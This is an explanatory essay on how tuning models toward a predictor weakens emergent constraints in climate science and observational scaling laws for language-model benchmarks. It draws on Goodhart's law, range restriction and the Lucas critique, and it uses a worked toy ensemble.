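# How optimizing models for a predictor weakens its link to what it forecasts, in climate science and AI

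## How can differences between models be used to make a forecast?

Climate scientists use emergent constraints to forecast part of the future climate from something they can measure today. AI researchers use observational scaling laws to forecast how well a language model will do at one task from its scores on other tests. The two methods work in much the same way. Researchers collect many different models and find two quantities that rise and fall together across them. They then use the quantity they can already measure (the predictor) to estimate the one they can't measure yet (the outcome).

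This kind of forecast can become unreliable when the people who build the models also care about the predictor. If they adjust their models until the predictor has the right value, or a high one, its old relationship with the outcome may not hold. Whether it does depends on how they made the adjustment, and understanding why requires knowing what the models are and where their differences come from.

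### Climate models and their uncertain settings

A climate model is a computer program that simulates the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice. It divides them into boxes and solves equations for how air, water and heat move between the boxes. A typical recent model has about four million boxes for the atmosphere alone, according to *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities*, a review by Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues (2020).

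Each box is much wider than a cloud, so the program can't follow individual clouds. Instead, developers write an approximate formula that estimates the clouds' combined effect from things the model does track, such as the temperature and humidity of the box. Climate scientists call this a parameterization. There are usually several defensible ways to write one, and most of these formulas contain numbers that nobody knows exactly.

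Developers have to choose a value for each of these numbers. In *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning*, Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues (2017) define tuning as adjusting the uncertain values until the model's output as a whole agrees with chosen observations of the real climate. They consider it a fundamental part of climate modelling and want scientists who compare models to account for it more systematically. One risk is that a model can match observations of today's climate because two of its errors cancel, not because it represents the climate correctly.

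Research groups have built a few dozen climate models. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) collects runs in which these models all simulate the same experiments, so that differences in the results come from the models and not from different assumptions about emissions. Its numbered phases include CMIP3, CMIP5, CMIP6 and now CMIP7. Scientists call a set of models compared in this way an ensemble, and a CMIP ensemble typically has between 10 and 40 members. Another kind, the perturbed-parameter ensemble, is easier to produce and consists of many versions of one model that differ only in their uncertain settings.

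The best-known number from these experiments is climate sensitivity, the long-run global warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Williamson and colleagues report a range of 1.5 to 6 °C across the models of the time. The United Nations' climate science panel, the IPCC, used several lines of evidence in its Sixth Assessment Report to reach a best estimate of 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. A related number, the transient climate response, is the warming by the time carbon dioxide has doubled after rising 1% a year for about 70 years. It is smaller than climate sensitivity because the oceans are still warming at that point.

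Clouds account for much of the disagreement between models. Low clouds reflect sunlight, so if warming thins them out, the planet absorbs more sunlight and warms further. Cloud feedback is the amount by which changes in clouds strengthen or weaken warming. In CMIP6 models, it ranged from −0.36 to +1.17 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, so the models disagree even on whether clouds weaken or strengthen warming. Comparisons of models with past warming also have to account for aerosol forcing, the mostly cooling effect of airborne particles on the Earth's energy balance, because it has offset some of the warming from greenhouse gases.

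Weather forecasters shrink a similar spread between their models by testing them. They forecast a hurricane's path, see where it goes, and keep the formulas that did best, so the models improve over many hurricanes. Nobody can do this for the climate of 2100, because there is only one Earth and the answer will arrive too late to be useful.

### Snow in spring and snow in the next century

So climate scientists looked for something they could check now to stand in for what they could not. An early and unusually clean example involves the snow-albedo feedback (albedo is the share of sunlight that a surface reflects). When the climate warms, snow retreats and exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight, and the extra heat melts more snow. Hall and Qu (2006), in *Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback*, noticed that a version of this happens every spring.

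They first worked out what the models disagreed about. The strength of the feedback is a product:

extra sunlight absorbed per degree = incoming sunlight × (change in the planet's reflectivity per unit change at the surface) × (loss of surface reflectivity per degree)

The middle term hardly varied between models. In most of them, a change in the ground's reflectivity changed the planet's reflectivity by about half as much, to within 10%. The last term varied threefold, so it was the one to estimate more precisely.

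Hall and Qu then calculated two numbers for each of 17 models. The predictor was the drop in reflectivity of northern land between April and May in the simulated twentieth century, divided by the rise in temperature between those months. The outcome was the drop in April reflectivity between the twentieth century and the twenty-second, divided by the April warming over that time. They plotted the outcome against the predictor, with a dot for each model, and fitted a straight line. The predictor accounted for 92% of the variation in the outcome (r² = 0.92). The slope was nearly one, so a model lost about as much reflectivity per degree over two centuries as it did per degree each spring.

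Finally, Hall and Qu combined nearly 20 years of satellite measurements of reflectivity with temperature records and marked the result on the horizontal axis. The height of the line at that mark is an estimate of the real long-term feedback. Three models came very close to the observed range. Eleven had a feedback that was clearly too weak, and three had one that was too strong, though by no more than 20%.

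The satellite figure is also uncertain. The instruments measured reflected light in a single visible band, and converting this to total reflectivity introduces errors that Hall and Qu could not quantify. They argued that these errors were unlikely to explain why the outlying models disagree with the satellite figure. For the weakest of those models to be realistic, the satellite record would have to overstate the April-to-May drop in reflectivity by a factor of two.

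Why should one spring say anything about the next century? The review by Williamson and colleagues contains a simple piece of theory that helps here. Take some quantity that drifts back to equilibrium over a typical time τ after a disturbance, and push it up and down with a regular cycle of frequency ω. Its long-run sensitivity to a permanent push is then

long-run sensitivity = (size of its swing ÷ size of the push) × √(1 + ω²τ²)

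Under a yearly cycle, the square root is about 1.03 for something that adjusts in two weeks, so the seasonal swing nearly equals the long-run response. Snow is a good case because it responds fast, which is why its slope is near one. For something that takes five years to adjust, such as a slow store of carbon, the factor is about 31. The seasonal swing would then be a small fraction of the eventual change, and if the adjustment time τ also differed from model to model, the dots would scatter.

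The second reason, which matters more for this report, is that one model setting affects both the predictor and the outcome. Hall and Qu had preliminary evidence that the feedback was stronger in models whose developers had prescribed a higher reflectivity for deep snow. If a model's snow is rather dull, losing it makes little difference to how much sunlight the surface reflects, whether the snow melts in May or is lost to warming by 2150.

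Hall and Qu also hoped that developers would use the result. Better measurements would expose the errors in spring, developers would correct them, and the forecasts would converge. So an early emergent constraint already came with a recommendation to adjust models towards its predictor. (The relationship itself turned up again in CMIP5 and CMIP6.)

### Reading off the answer, with its error

In symbols, the fitted line is

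outcome = a + b × predictor

and the forecast is the value of the line at the observed predictor. The forecast has two sources of error, if one trusts the line. The models scatter around it, with a standard deviation of, say, σ, and the observation has a measurement error s, which the slope multiplies. Williamson and colleagues give the combined standard deviation as √(σ² + b²s²).

A constraint that Peter Cox and colleagues proposed in 2018 illustrates the arithmetic, although other scientists dispute the physical argument behind it. It uses a measure of how much global temperature varies from year to year to predict climate sensitivity. Williamson and Sansom (2019), in *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?* (this is a different Williamson), refitted the line and got an intercept of 1.23 and a slope of 12.06. The observed value of the predictor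 is 0.13, so the forecast climate sensitivity is 1.23 + 12.06 × 0.13, or 2.8 °C.

The scatter around the line is 0.59 °C. The measurement error is 0.016, which becomes 0.19 °C after multiplying by the slope. Combined, they give an uncertainty of about 0.62 °C. The middle 66% of the resulting bell curve runs from roughly 2.2 to 3.4 °C, the same range that Cox and colleagues published. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the scatter between models, so a more precise measurement would hardly narrow the range.

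### What an emergent constraint needs

Williamson and colleagues list the conditions that must hold before a line fitted to a scatter plot is worth using for a forecast, since a line can be fitted to any set of points.

The models should spread widely on the predictor compared with the error in the real-world measurement. If that error covers the models' whole range, the observation can't show which end of the range is closer to reality. The observed value should preferably also lie inside the models' range, since otherwise the forecast depends on extending the fitted line beyond the models. If the simulations are short, random variation in each model's predictor value flattens the fitted slope. The outcome also has to vary between models, since otherwise there is no range of forecasts to narrow.

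The relationship also has to be the same in every model, for a physical reason that scientists can state and test. A strong correlation isn't enough. Climate models produce many variables, and just 100 of them make 4,950 pairs. With only a few dozen models, some of those pairs will correlate strongly by chance. Models also often share computer code, so there are fewer independent data points than models.

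A relationship can be tested on models that weren't used to find it, and some relationships fail this test. A 2018 constraint on how fast global rainfall increases with warming disappeared when a later study looked for it in CMIP6. Perturbed-parameter ensembles call for particular care because they vary only a handful of settings in one program, so they tend to bring out relationships that are built into that program's equations. In one such ensemble, made with the British model HadCM3, the part of cloud feedback that involves outgoing heat correlated strongly with climate sensitivity, but the correlation was absent across models from different groups.

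The real world must also follow the same relationship as the models. This is the hardest condition to check, and Williamson and Sansom think the usual practice gets it wrong. The standard calculation treats the Earth as one more model. It assumes that once we know the Earth's value for the predictor, we have no reason to expect its outcome to differ from that of a model with the same value. But if every model leaves out some process that affects the outcome, we do have such a reason, and the published error range is too narrow. Williamson and Sansom instead let the Earth's line differ somewhat from the models' line, with extra scatter around it. How much it differs is a matter of judgement that depends on how well scientists understand the physics.

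This objection is much stronger in some cases than in others. Spring snow involves a simple process that satellites can observe directly, while climate sensitivity depends on many processes, including clouds, which models handle worst.

Compensating errors in the models can cause the Earth to depart from the line. Williamson and colleagues give an example from the water cycle. Leaves catch some rain, which evaporates without reaching the soil, and many models underestimate this evaporation. A developer can make up the shortfall by letting plants give off too much water from the soil, so that total evaporation comes out right. If a constraint then uses the water plants give off from the soil as its predictor, the models' values are all too high, so an accurate real-world measurement produces a biased forecast.

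A relationship can also hold for a while and then stop. Arctic summer sea ice has a feedback much like that of snow, and across the CMIP5 models the feedback's seasonal strength predicts its long-term strength. This relationship begins to break down in the second half of this century, when most of the models have no summer ice left.

### Benchmarks as predictors

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions or write code. Researchers compare these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Common benchmarks in 2024 included MMLU for general knowledge, GSM8K for mathematical word problems and HumanEval for programming. Like the spring snow measurement, a benchmark score is fairly easy to get, and people hope to learn from it about something they haven't measured.

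Older forecasts of a language model's performance were based on the amount of computing used to train it. This works best within a single family of models, because developers differ in how much ability they get from the same amount of computing. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, proposed using benchmark scores instead. They hypothesized that a few underlying abilities drive both a model's scores on standard benchmarks and its performance on more complicated tasks. If so, one can fit the relationship across models from many developers (they used about a hundred models) and use a model's known scores to forecast a result that nobody has measured yet.

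Climate scientists fit a line to models and apply it to the Earth, whereas AI researchers fit a line to language models and apply it to another language model. The AI forecast is safe only if the new model was made in roughly the same way as the old ones, and developers change their training methods all the time. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Their assumptions don't account for contamination, which is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data.

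### Where the differences have to come from

Both methods therefore require models to differ on the predictor for reasons that also affect the outcome. In the snow case the reason is the brightness of the snow, and in Ruan and colleagues' proposal it is a few general abilities. This means emergent constraints depend on climate models being wrong in different ways, because if every model were perfect, all the dots would sit in one place and there would be no line to fit.

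Suppose every modelling group tries to match the satellite figure for spring snow. A group whose snow is too dull can brighten it, which improves both its predictor and its long-term feedback because the same setting controls both. If all the groups do this, the correlation disappears, but only because they have corrected the errors that produced it. Alternatively, a group could adjust something else that changes the April-to-May figure but has little effect on the long-term response. If enough groups do that, the models agree on the predictor and still disagree about the future. Statisticians use the term range restriction for the fall in a correlation when only cases with similar predictor values remain. It would be hard to tell from the bunched-up dots alone which kind of adjustment the groups had made.

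Williamson and colleagues worried that modelling groups might steer their models towards an accepted constraint, perhaps without meaning to, because researchers don't like to publish a forecast far outside the consensus. Their example is nitrogen, which plants need to grow but many older models left out. Adding it to a model tends to reduce the carbon that land is expected to store. A group that wanted to stay in line with an earlier constraint could cancel this reduction by making plants respond too strongly to carbon dioxide. The forecast would then agree with the old one, but the model would contain a new error. As of 2020, they knew of no case where a constraint had narrowed the spread of a new ensemble too far.

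Developers of language models usually aim for the highest score rather than a measured value, so the dots need not cluster. If they raise a score by making the model more capable in general, the forecast should still work. But they can also raise it through test-task training, which uses material that resembles the benchmark's tasks but not necessarily its actual questions. Contamination can raise a score too, whether or not anyone intended it. The models' benchmark scores may then differ as widely as before, but part of the difference reflects how much each model's training data resembled or included the test.

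## What does optimizing the predictor do to the correlation?

We start with an invented ensemble to see what each kind of adjustment does, because we know why each model in it has its predictor value.

Give each model three random numbers, drawn independently. One of them, θ (theta), affects both the predictor X and the outcome Y. Another, φ (phi), affects only the predictor, and ψ (psi) affects only the outcome:

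X = θ + φ

Y = θ + ψ

In the snow example, θ would be the brightness of deep snow, and φ would be anything that changes the April-to-May figure but not the long-term feedback. For a language model, θ could be general ability and φ could be how well its training happens to suit one benchmark.

θ, φ and ψ each average zero. θ has a variance of 1, and φ and ψ each have a variance of 0.25. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which this section also calls the spread. The variances of independent numbers add up, so X and Y each have a variance of 1.25 and a spread of about 1.12. X and Y share only θ, so their covariance, which measures how far they vary together, equals θ's variance of 1. Their correlation is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8.

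The best straight line for forecasting Y from X also has a slope of 0.8, the covariance divided by the variance of X. The slope is less than one because part of a high X usually comes from φ, which doesn't affect Y. The models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of √(1.25 × (1 − 0.8²)), or 0.67.

Suppose scientists measure X in the real world and get 1. If the measurement is exact and the Earth follows the same relationship between X and Y as the models, the forecast for Y is 0.8, plus or minus 0.67.

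### Three ways to match an observation

Now bring every model's X close to 1, leaving small random misses with a variance of 0.04 (a spread of 0.2).

One way to match the observation is to adjust φ. A group whose model has a θ of −0.5 sets φ to about 1.5, and a group with a θ of 2 sets it to about −1. Every X is now 1 plus a small error unrelated to θ, so the correlation is zero. No model's Y has changed, so the outcomes still average 0 with a spread of 1.12. The groups have matched the observation without learning anything about the future from it. In climate science, the best-known suspected example involves aerosol forcing. When developers match past warming, strong cooling by particles can hide a model's excessive response to greenhouse gases.

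The groups could instead adjust θ, each setting it to 1 − φ plus a small miss, so Y becomes 1 − φ + miss + ψ. The variance of Y is then 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.54, which gives a spread of 0.73. X and Y now have only the miss in common, so their covariance is 0.04 and their correlation is 0.04 ÷ (0.2 × 0.73), or about 0.27. The groups have learned something in this case, but the correlation has fallen nearly as far.

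Or nobody adjusts anything, and a researcher discards the models whose X is far from 1. Keeping only those within about 0.35 of the target would leave the required variance of 0.04, at the cost of roughly five-sixths of the ensemble. This is range restriction, and a standard formula gives its effect. Let r be the old correlation and u the ratio of the new spread in X to the old one. Discarding models by their X doesn't move the line or change the scatter around it. Of the old variance in Y, a share r² followed X, and this shrinks by a factor of u². The remaining share, 1 − r², stays as it was. The spread of Y therefore shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r² + r²u²), and the part of it that follows X shrinks from r to ru. Dividing one by the other gives the new correlation:

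r′ = ru ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.8 and u = 0.2 ÷ 1.118 = 0.179, the numerator is 0.143 and the denominator is 0.617. The correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.23, and the spread of Y falls from 1.118 to 1.118 × 0.617 = 0.69.

| | Correlation | Average outcome | Spread of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ensemble | 0.80 | 0 | 1.12 |
| Groups adjust φ | 0 | 0 | 1.12 |
| Groups adjust θ | 0.27 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
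| Researcher discards models | 0.23 | 0.8 | 0.69 |

The correlation collapses in every case, so its collapse is almost no help in judging whether optimizing the predictor was worthwhile. Its exact value doesn't help much either, because in an ensemble of 40 models, about as large as CMIP ensembles get, chance alone can easily produce a correlation anywhere between −0.3 and 0.3 when the true one is zero. The spread of outcomes is more useful. With 40 models, the uncertainty in a standard deviation is about 11%, which is usually small enough to distinguish a standard deviation of 0.73 from one of 1.12.

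A smaller spread doesn't prove that the forecasts are accurate, though. If the measurement of X is wrong, groups that adjust θ will converge on the wrong outcome. Groups will also converge if they copy one another's forecasts.

Most real tuning probably changes both θ and φ. Suppose each group closes part of its gap to the target through θ and the rest through φ, ignoring the small misses. The spread of outcomes falls from 1.12 to 0.91 if a quarter of the correction goes into θ, to 0.75 if half does, and to 0.67 if four-fifths does. If all of it does, the spread rises slightly to 0.71. Four-fifths is the best share because that is how much of a model's distance from the average typically comes from θ. A group that puts the whole correction into θ changes it too much, which is why the average outcome in the table is 1.0 when the original line gives 0.8. But a group can get most of the reduction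 in spread without getting the split exactly right.

### Range restriction in exam scores

*On the Effect of Range Restriction on Coefficient Estimation* traces the result behind the range restriction formula to Karl Pearson in 1903. The paper gives two conditions for this result: the relationship must be a straight line, and the scatter around it must be the same everywhere.

*Direct Selection*, a textbook chapter, uses real data from 668 people who took both of the main American college admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT. Their scores on the two tests have a correlation of 0.66. Among those who scored above 1200 on the SAT, as at a college with that minimum, the correlation drops to 0.43. The spread of SAT scores in this group is 0.51 times the original, and the formula then predicts a correlation of 0.41, close to the actual value even though exam scores only roughly meet Pearson's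 conditions. The correlation is lower because these students' SAT scores are more alike, not because the SAT has stopped measuring anything.

Psychologists usually run the calculation backwards. They observe the weak correlation among the people an employer or college admitted, and estimate what it would have been among everyone who applied. R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* gives this version:

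R = (rS ÷ s) ÷ √(1 − r² + r²S² ÷ s²)

Here r and s are the correlation and the predictor's spread in the restricted group, and R and S are the same quantities in the full group.

This formula is designed for people who were selected rather than changed, so it can fail to recover the relationship that tuning has hidden in a climate ensemble. In the invented ensemble, it correctly returns 0.8 when a researcher has discarded models. If the groups adjusted θ, it returns 0.85, which is close. If they adjusted φ, it returns zero, because the ensemble contains no correlation to recover.

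### When tuning can only go part of the way

Real groups can't always reach the target, because each setting has a plausible range and a model with a poor structure will miss the observation whatever value its developers choose. *Theory-based emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (Nijsse, 2020) considers how this affects an emergent constraint, using two hypothetical diagrams. In both, the underlying relationship is Y = X. Each model comes in several versions with different settings, and its developers pick the version whose X is closest to the observation.

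In Nijsse's first diagram, each model sits somewhat off the main line, but changing its settings moves X and Y together by equal amounts. This is equivalent to adjusting θ within limits. In the second diagram, each model has a point on the main line, and its versions scatter randomly around that point in both X and Y. Developers who pick the version with the best X are then choosing a convenient φ, and they get whatever Y comes with it. Nijsse concludes that both kinds of tuning mainly change the slope of the fitted line and don't greatly bias the forecast, but warns that there may be many other cases.

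The invented ensemble shows which way the slope goes. If the target is 0, the ensemble's average, and each group can move its model's X by at most 1, about 63% of the models hit the target exactly and the others move closer without reaching it.

If the groups adjust φ, the slope nearly doubles, from 0.8 to 1.57. The dots on the scatter plot move horizontally towards the target but not vertically, so the line gets steeper. If they adjust θ, the slope falls to 0.61. A model with an X of 2 would on average have had a Y of 1.6. Lowering its X by 1 also lowers its Y by 1, to 0.6, which is below the 0.8 that the old line gives for an X of 1. Models on the other side of the target end up above the old line by the same amount, so the line flattens.

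Surprisingly, the correlation is still 0.68 after the φ adjustment, from which the groups learned nothing, but only 0.40 after the θ adjustment, which cut the spread of outcomes from 1.12 to 0.74. Anyone who judged the two ensembles by correlation would wrongly prefer the φ-adjusted one.

When the target is at the average, neither kind of tuning biases the forecast. Nijsse's reassurance holds less well when the target is further from the average. With a target of 1, the original line forecasts 0.80, a line refitted after limited θ adjustments forecasts 0.87, and one refitted after limited φ adjustments forecasts 0.51. The φ error of 0.29 is less than half the forecast's uncertainty of 0.67, but I wouldn't call it negligible.

 

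Nijsse also raises the opposite possibility, that some emergent relationships appear only because tuning has removed the models that would have obscured them.

### Pushing a score up

Developers who are after a high benchmark score, and not a fixed value, have no point at which they would all stop.

Suppose every developer prepares for the benchmark equally, which adds 1 to every φ. The correlation is still 0.8, because adding the same number to every X doesn't change how X and Y vary together. A scatter plot of the new models looks normal. But their outcomes haven't improved, so the line fitted to the older models now gives forecasts that are 0.8 too high. The correct line has the same slope and an intercept 0.8 lower.

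A real improvement instead adds 1 to every θ. Scores again rise by 1 and the correlation is still 0.8, but outcomes rise by 1 too. The old line forecasts a gain of 0.8, which is slightly too low. Neither the correlation nor the spread of outcomes distinguishes the two cases, so someone has to measure the outcome in some of the new models and see whether its level has risen.

Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, analysed a more general version of this problem. They assume that a statistician fits a forecasting formula to honest data, and that people who know the formula then manipulate their predictor values, at some cost to themselves. If the cost depends on the absolute size of the manipulation, the statistician should lower the formula's starting point, as with the equal boost above. If it depends on the percentage, the slopes should come down instead.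 (In the invented ensemble, inflating every score by a quarter would call for a slope of 0.64 instead of 0.8.)

They also show that standard cross-validation doesn't detect the error. In cross-validation, a statistician sets aside part of the data, fits the formula to the rest and checks it on the part set aside. Since all of that data predates the manipulation, the formula passes the check.

Some developers prepare more than others, and with real benchmarks the differences can be large. Suppose the boosts still average 1 but vary, so that the variance of φ rises from 0.25 to 1. If the boosts are unrelated to θ, the variance of X becomes 2 and the correlation falls to 1 ÷ √(2 × 1.25), or 0.63.

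The correlation falls further if the developers of weaker models prepare more. Suppose they raise φ enough to make up, on average, half of their model's shortfall in θ, and the variance of φ is still 1. The covariance between θ and φ is then −0.5. The variance of X is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, its covariance with Y is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the correlation is 0.5 ÷ 1.118, or 0.45. The standard deviation of the scores is 1.00, close to the original 1.12, so the scores themselves would not look odd.

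The last column of this table gives the typical forecasting error after someone has refitted the line to the boosted models:

| Boost to φ | Correlation | Slope | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or the same for all | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| Varies, unrelated to θ | 0.63 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Larger for weaker models | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Larger for stronger models | 0.77 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

Ignoring the scores and guessing the average outcome every time would give a typical error of 1.12, so when weaker models get the larger boosts, the benchmark is barely better than no benchmark. When stronger models get the larger boosts, the correlation hardly changes, so a forecaster who checked only the correlation would not notice that the slope is still much too low for the old line to work.

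All of these numbers assume that φ follows something like a bell curve, where extreme values are very rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines the same equation, a measure equal to a goal plus an error, with other kinds of error. If the error follows a bell curve, pushing the measure up does little harm. But if the error has many more extreme values than a bell curve allows, and more than the goal has, the correlation between the measure and the goal becomes negative among the very highest values of the measure. For a benchmark, that would mean that a few developers had prepared so heavily that their models made up most of the top of the ranking, and that a higher place there tended to indicate a worse model.

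### Goodhart's law

This effect is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, whose original remark was about central banks. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the money supply. Of the several ways to measure it, each bank tended to choose the one that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart was struck that the worst breakdowns were in the measures the banks had chosen.

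Part of this could have been bad luck. The oil shock and a property crash had disrupted the economy. The measure had also been picked for its excellent record, and some of that record was probably due to chance. But chance would only bring the chosen measure down to the level of the others, not below it.

Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney in 1975 that any pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" once somebody relies on it to control things. The remark was offhand, meant humorously and based on a few observations. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it its best-known form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

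In the invented ensemble, Goodhart's version is true of every attempt to match the observation, including the θ adjustment that improved the models, so it's a poor guide to whether any harm was done. An equal boost also leaves the correlation unchanged, but it makes every forecast wrong.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms that people had been calling Goodhart's law, and most of them match a case above.

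Regressional Goodhart, as Manheim and Garrabrant call it, comes from selection. Choosing models for their X also means choosing them for their φ, so the models that a researcher keeps near an X of 1 have an average θ of only 0.8. Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect can't be avoided with an imperfect measure, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as apparently the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, because a forecaster can use probability theory to adjust high values downward in advance. The fitted line already does this, since its slope is 0.8 instead of 1.

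Adjusting θ is their "shared cause intervention". In their example, a teacher trains students in general test-taking skills. Scores on two different tests then become less closely related, because the students differ less in skills that affect both. The students aren't necessarily worse off. Adjusting φ is "metric manipulation", where the teacher changes the grades instead. Both are forms of causal Goodhart, in which somebody intervenes in the system instead of just selecting from it. The distinction between intervening and selecting matters most for tuning.

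The unequal boosts are closer to adversarial Goodhart, which involves people with different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to turn in more of them. A similar conflict exists between a developer who wants a high score and a forecaster who wants an informative one.

The remaining type, extremal Goodhart, occurs when optimization pushes a system into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. It can't happen in the invented ensemble, because the relationship there is the same straight line everywhere. The Arctic sea ice relationship is a better example of the underlying problem because it fails once the summer ice has gone, though nobody is optimizing anything in that case.

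### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas made a more exact version of Goodhart's point in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. He argued that the relationships economists fit to past data depend on how people make decisions, which changes when policy changes. Economists therefore can't use a relationship fitted under one policy to forecast the effects of another.

One of Lucas's examples has almost the same mathematics as the invented ensemble. A business sees the price of its product rise. If customers want more of that product in particular, the business should produce more. If all prices are rising, it shouldn't. It can't tell immediately which is happening, because it sees only the sum, just as a forecaster sees X but not θ and φ. The sensible response is to treat a fraction of any unexpected rise as real demand:

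fraction = variance of product-specific price changes ÷ (that variance + variance of unexpected general price changes)

With variances of 1 and 0.25 this is 0.8, for the same reason that the slope was 0.8.

As long as policy is steady, an economist will see output rise whenever inflation does, and might recommend more inflation. But if the central bank raises inflation permanently, businesses come to expect it, and the line relating output to inflation drops until the extra output is gone. As with the equal boost, the slope stays the same but the forecasts are wrong. If the bank instead makes inflation more erratic, the second variance grows, businesses respond less to any given price rise, and the line flattens, as it did with unequal boosts.

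Lucas thought economists could still make forecasts if a government followed a known rule, because they could work out how people would respond to the rule and include that response. For this reason, Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, considers Goodhart's law somewhat more pessimistic than Lucas's argument. The same remedy would work on benchmark scores if developers disclosed how much they had prepared, since a forecaster who knew that every score contained a boost of 1 could subtract it.

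The critique applies quite differently to the two fields because they differ in who responds. Climate modellers respond to an observation by adjusting their models, but this doesn't change the Earth. Suppose every group adjusts φ, so that the tuned ensemble has no correlation and its outcomes are spread over 0 ± 1.12. Someone who had kept the runs from before the tuning could still fit the old line to them and forecast 0.8 ± 0.67, and that forecast would be as good as before. The groups could no longer test the relationship on their new models, which would be a real loss, but the tuning wouldn't have made the relationship false.

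With language models, the forecast is about the next model, and its developers may have raised its φ. Keeping the old results doesn't help much, because the new model may not follow the line fitted to earlier models.

Climate scientists have this advantage only if they have some models that nobody has tuned to the predictor. Such models may be hard to find because, as Nijsse points out, developers have tuned all climate models to the observational record, at least implicitly and sometimes explicitly.

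## Which observations are climate models tuned to?

Climate scientists have far more measurements than any modeling group could tune to. Almost every group adjusts its model until the simulated planet absorbs about as much energy from the sun as it loses to space. Groups disagree about whether to also tune to the warming since the nineteenth century. Some developers who don't tune to it still look at it when they decide which version of a model to keep.

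### From a column of air to a whole planet

Developers tune climate models in stages because a complete model is slow to run and its errors are hard to trace. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* includes a 2014 survey in which 23 modelling centres described how they tune their models.

Modellers start by tuning one formula at a time, such as the one for convective clouds. They often run it in a single column of air and compare the result with a much more detailed simulation of the same clouds. In the survey, 44% of centres adjusted settings this way.

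Next they tune the atmosphere and land together while holding sea temperatures fixed, usually at observed values. The ocean can't drift, so a few simulated years are enough to see how a new cloud setting changes the energy balance. More centres made adjustments at this stage (83%) than at any other, and 48% also tuned the ocean on its own.

Developers then join the atmosphere to the ocean and run the model under the conditions of about 1850. At this stage, 74% of centres made adjustments. Developers want a stable climate because any drift would later mix with the warming from greenhouse gases. But the deep ocean takes centuries or longer to settle, and some problems appear late. *The path towards CESM3 and status of coupled simulations* (Hannay, 2026) describes one in CESM3, a climate model from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR). The Labrador Sea froze over in 30% of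 the development runs, in some cases only after 200 simulated years.

Finally, a modelling centre may simulate the period from 1850 to the present, using recorded changes in greenhouse gases, airborne particles and volcanic eruptions. Only 21% of centres used these historical runs to adjust their models' settings.

### Energy balance and clouds

In the survey, 70% of centres named the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere as a decisive target. Global average temperature came next, at 26%. The two are closely connected because an error of 1 watt per square metre in the balance changes a coupled model's temperature by about 0.5 to 1.5 °C.

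Clouds are the obvious thing to adjust. Their formulas contain some of the least certain numbers in the model, and they cool the planet by about 20 watts per square metre overall, so a 5% change in their effect can create or remove an error of about 1 watt per square metre. Modellers commonly adjust how fast ice crystals fall. If the crystals fall faster, there is less ice cloud, so the planet absorbs more sunlight but also loses more heat to space. In the survey, 65% of centres frequently adjusted the formulas for cloud droplets and ice crystals, 52% frequently adjusted convection, and 52% frequently adjusted the share of each grid box that clouds cover.

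Developers at 79% of centres also adjusted the brightness of snow occasionally. Hall and Qu suspected that this setting links spring snow to the long-term snow feedback, but developers usually change it to correct the energy balance rather than to match the April-to-May drop in reflectivity.

A climate model's energy budget can come close to balance despite large errors. *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model* (2025) gives an example from ICON, a German climate model. The starting version came close to balance only because it absorbed too much sunlight and also lost too much heat. Its clouds covered 59.3% of the globe, which was too little. To correct this by hand, the researchers varied 13 settings and used about 300 simulations.

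Developers can also adjust a cloud setting to meet a target that has little to do with clouds. Mauritsen, Bader and colleagues (2019), in *Developments in the MPI-M Earth System Model version 1.2 (MPI-ESM1.2)*, describe a model from the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg that had too little Arctic sea ice when its global average temperature was about 14 °C. Adjusting the usual sea-ice settings couldn't fix this, so the developers cooled the simulated planet to about 13.6 °C by lowering the humidity at which clouds form near the surface.

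### How much past warming counts

Centres in the survey agreed much less about whether to tune to twentieth-century warming. Thirty percent would not consider it at all, while 35% rated it very important or decisive. A smaller share, 21%, adjusted settings in historical runs, probably because developers can estimate a model's warming from shorter experiments.

Schmidt, Bader and colleagues (2017), in *Practice and philosophy of climate model tuning across six U.S. modeling centers*, report that none of the six centres tuned directly to the historical temperature trend or to a chosen climate sensitivity. But some of them used limits that depend on knowing that the Earth has warmed.

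NCAR and the Department of Energy aimed to keep the cooling from airborne particles below about 1.5 watts per square metre. The Department of Energy also checked that its model was warmer under the conditions of 2000 than those of 1850. NCAR judged its model mainly by whether it produced a reasonable historical trend, although nobody explicitly tuned to that trend.

The Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL) used its previous model as a guide because it had simulated past warming fairly well, though it warmed more than the Earth had. GFDL chose a new atmospheric component whose forcing and feedbacks together suggested about 15% less warming than in the previous model. This gave GFDL only loose control over the finished model's warming, which turned out to be less than the Earth's.

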